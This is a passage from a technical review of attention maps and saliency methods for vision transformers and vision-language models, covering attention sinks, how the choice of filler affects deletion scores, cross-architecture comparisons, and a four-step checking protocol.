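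Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, keep the class token but stop the patches from attending to each other. In their model, HiT, attention updates only the class token, and MLPs update only the patches:

$$c_{\ell+1} = c_\ell + \text{MSA}(c_\ell, x_\ell), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \text{MLP}(x_\ell)$$

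Here $c$ is the class token and $x$ the patches. Apart from a step that averages neighbouring patches, each patch token then contains only local information. The class score is a sum of contributions from single patches, and the map shows these contributions directly. The residual connection does not undermine this, because the sum includes every layer. But the attention weights still depend on the rest of the image, so a patch's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it.

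### Removing a sink without changing the answer

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* changes the attention inside trained vision-language models and measures the effect on their answers, the kind of intervention that the dispute about text called for. These models combine an image encoder with a language model, and the attention maps show how strongly the words of a question attend to the image.

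In these models, an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the language model's own sink, a text token. Copying the text token's key to eight random image tokens gave them 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, while a random key of the same length gave them at most 9%. To remove a sink, the researchers shifted its key along this direction to the median of all image keys, without changing queries or values.

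In four models with strong sinks and full attention, the edit had these effects:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the image attention on one token | 24% to 57% | 2% to 5% |
| Images whose brightest token lies on the object in question | 0% | 16% to 72% |

Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed. The sinks had received 29% to 77% of the image attention but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

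After the edit, the object became the brightest region because the sinks no longer outranked it, not because it gained attention. Forcing the freed attention onto the image instead of letting it go to the text sink raised attention to the object by a factor of up to 2.6 but did not improve accuracy. A brighter object on the map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the object more.

The cleaned map was still useful for finding evidence, so the weaker weights did contain information about where to look. When the models became uncertain, the researchers cropped the part of the image where the map was brightest and added it as a second picture. With Qwen3-VL-8B, crops from the raw map missed the object in 78% of cases, compared with 10% for crops from the cleaned map. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned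 one.

The result does not hold for every model. In most layers of Gemma-4, question tokens can attend only to nearby tokens and cannot reach the text sink. Its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and removing them clearly changed the output. Plain vision transformers have no text sink to take over, and removing their sinks can do severe damage. A sink therefore has to be tested in the model at hand before anyone can safely ignore it.

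### The filler can change the ranking

Deleted patches have to be replaced with something, and this filler may affect the model's output as well as the missing content. Poolpol and colleagues examined this with a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches either by painting over them with black, white or the lowest intensity in the image, or by attention masking, which blocks the patches inside the model so that no token can attend to them.

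The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better. Gradient rollout is rollout with attention weights multiplied by class gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
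| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient rollout was best with black patches and Grad-CAM with white patches or the lowest intensity. The two tied when attention masking was used. Their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the changes in ranking could be due to chance.

Comparing the methods with a random ranking gives clearer evidence. With black patches, no method was much better than random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The black value lay far outside the range of the scans. A model with three classes and no information would average about 0.33, so the tested model's confidence probably collapsed after the first few patches were blacked out, regardless of which ones they were. With attention masking, the same methods beat the random ranking by a wide margin. Someone who tested only with black patches might conclude that none of the maps explained the prediction.

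Comparing maps for a chosen class with maps that ignore the class is also a problem. With attention masking, where lower scores are better, plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407 and plain rollout 0.413, both well behind Grad-CAM at 0.336. But when Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, its score worsened to 0.475. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from its maps being computed for a specific class.

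The study covers one model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The study's two tables give different values for GMAR, 0.412 and 0.445, on what appears to be the same test, so GMAR's rank is uncertain.

Retraining the model can avoid the problem of unfamiliar filler. Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that removes the highest-ranked regions from the images and retrains the model. Several methods did little better than random rankings on this benchmark. But a retrained model can learn to use other regions, so the test no longer evaluates only the original model.

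### Comparing maps across architectures

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports an unusually good result for attention rollout. Its main data are small images of silicon wafers that show which chips work and which are defective. The researchers trained four kinds of model and mapped each with a method that suited its design, using rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the rest. They also applied RISE to all four. RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that left the predicted class's probability high.

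The table shows deletion areas. The last two columns are for MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs with marked defects.

| Model and map | Wafers, zeros as filler | Wafers, blur as filler | Wafers, RISE with zeros | MVTec AD, deletion | MVTec AD, overlap with defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.244 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
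| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.133 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.141 |

With zeros as filler, rollout has by far the best score of the four paired maps. This does not show that rollout is a better method than Grad-CAM, because the model and the map's resolution change along with the method. ViT-Tiny's map has 16 by 16 squares on these images, while Swin-Tiny's last stage has only 2 by 2, which is too coarse to rank small defects.

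Jeanneret and colleagues warn that differences in confidence can also distort such comparisons. If the model in the worked example started at a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9 and fell in proportion, the deletion area would drop from 0.051 to 0.034 with the same map. They therefore rescale each average curve by its own minimum and maximum before calculating the area. Lower confidence alone is unlikely to explain the wafer result, since it would reduce the insertion score, and ViT-Tiny also had the highest insertion score of the four paired maps.

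RISE gives a fairer comparison because it treats every model the same way. With RISE, all four models scored between 0.091 and 0.130, so most of the gap between them came from the maps. RISE also beat rollout on ViT-Tiny, which was rollout's best result, so even there rollout had missed a good deal of what mattered to the prediction.

With blur as filler, ResNet18 replaced rollout in first place. The paper suggests that the model can still recognise a small defect after blurring, which lowers the scores of maps that mark only a few small spots. Zeros are a natural filler for wafers, where they stand for the empty background, but photographs have no such neutral value. The paper concludes that a faithfulness score is a property of the combination of model, map and filler.

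Plausibility and faithfulness also conflicted on the photographs. Of the four maps, rollout on ViT-Tiny overlapped best with the marked defects but had the worst deletion score, so someone judging by eye would probably have chosen the least faithful map.

### Repeated scores are not repeated experiments

Su and Luo list the same ImageNet scores for the older methods as Leem and Seo, although the two papers describe different perturbation tests. Leem and Seo removed pixels, whereas Su and Luo set the 196 patches to zero one by one and averaged over five random seeds. Two different procedures are unlikely to give identical scores, so the two sets were probably not measured separately and do not independently confirm that AG-CAM is more faithful than rollout.

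This also affects BiCAM's own perturbation score on ImageNet, which is 0.382, compared with 0.369 for AG-CAM. If the AG-CAM score comes from the original test, the small difference may reflect the change of procedure. BiCAM's advantage comes entirely from the part of the test that removes the least important parts of the image first. When the most important parts were removed first, AG-CAM did slightly better, with an area of 0.161 compared with 0.165.

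Su and Luo's tests on images with two classes are better evidence for the ranking of the methods. On both COCO and PASCAL VOC, BiCAM had the best perturbation score, followed by AG-CAM, the relevance method and rollout.

### A short protocol

Four checks detect most of these problems. They assume that the model stays the same and that every map in a comparison either explains the same class or does not depend on class.

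1. Show the raw map beside the processed one and list every step between them. Readers can then see whether a clear outline comes from the weights or from removing, rescaling and cutting.
2. Run deletion and insertion on the map and on several random rankings of the same patches. If the map does not clearly beat the random rankings, the test gives no support for reading it as an explanation.
3. Replace the trained weights with random ones and make the map again. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produce much the same map after this change. Such a map reflects the structure of the image and cannot explain what the model learned.
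4. Repeat deletion and insertion with a second way of removing patches, for example attention masking as well as blur. Call one map more faithful than another only if the order holds for both, and report the uncertainty of each score.
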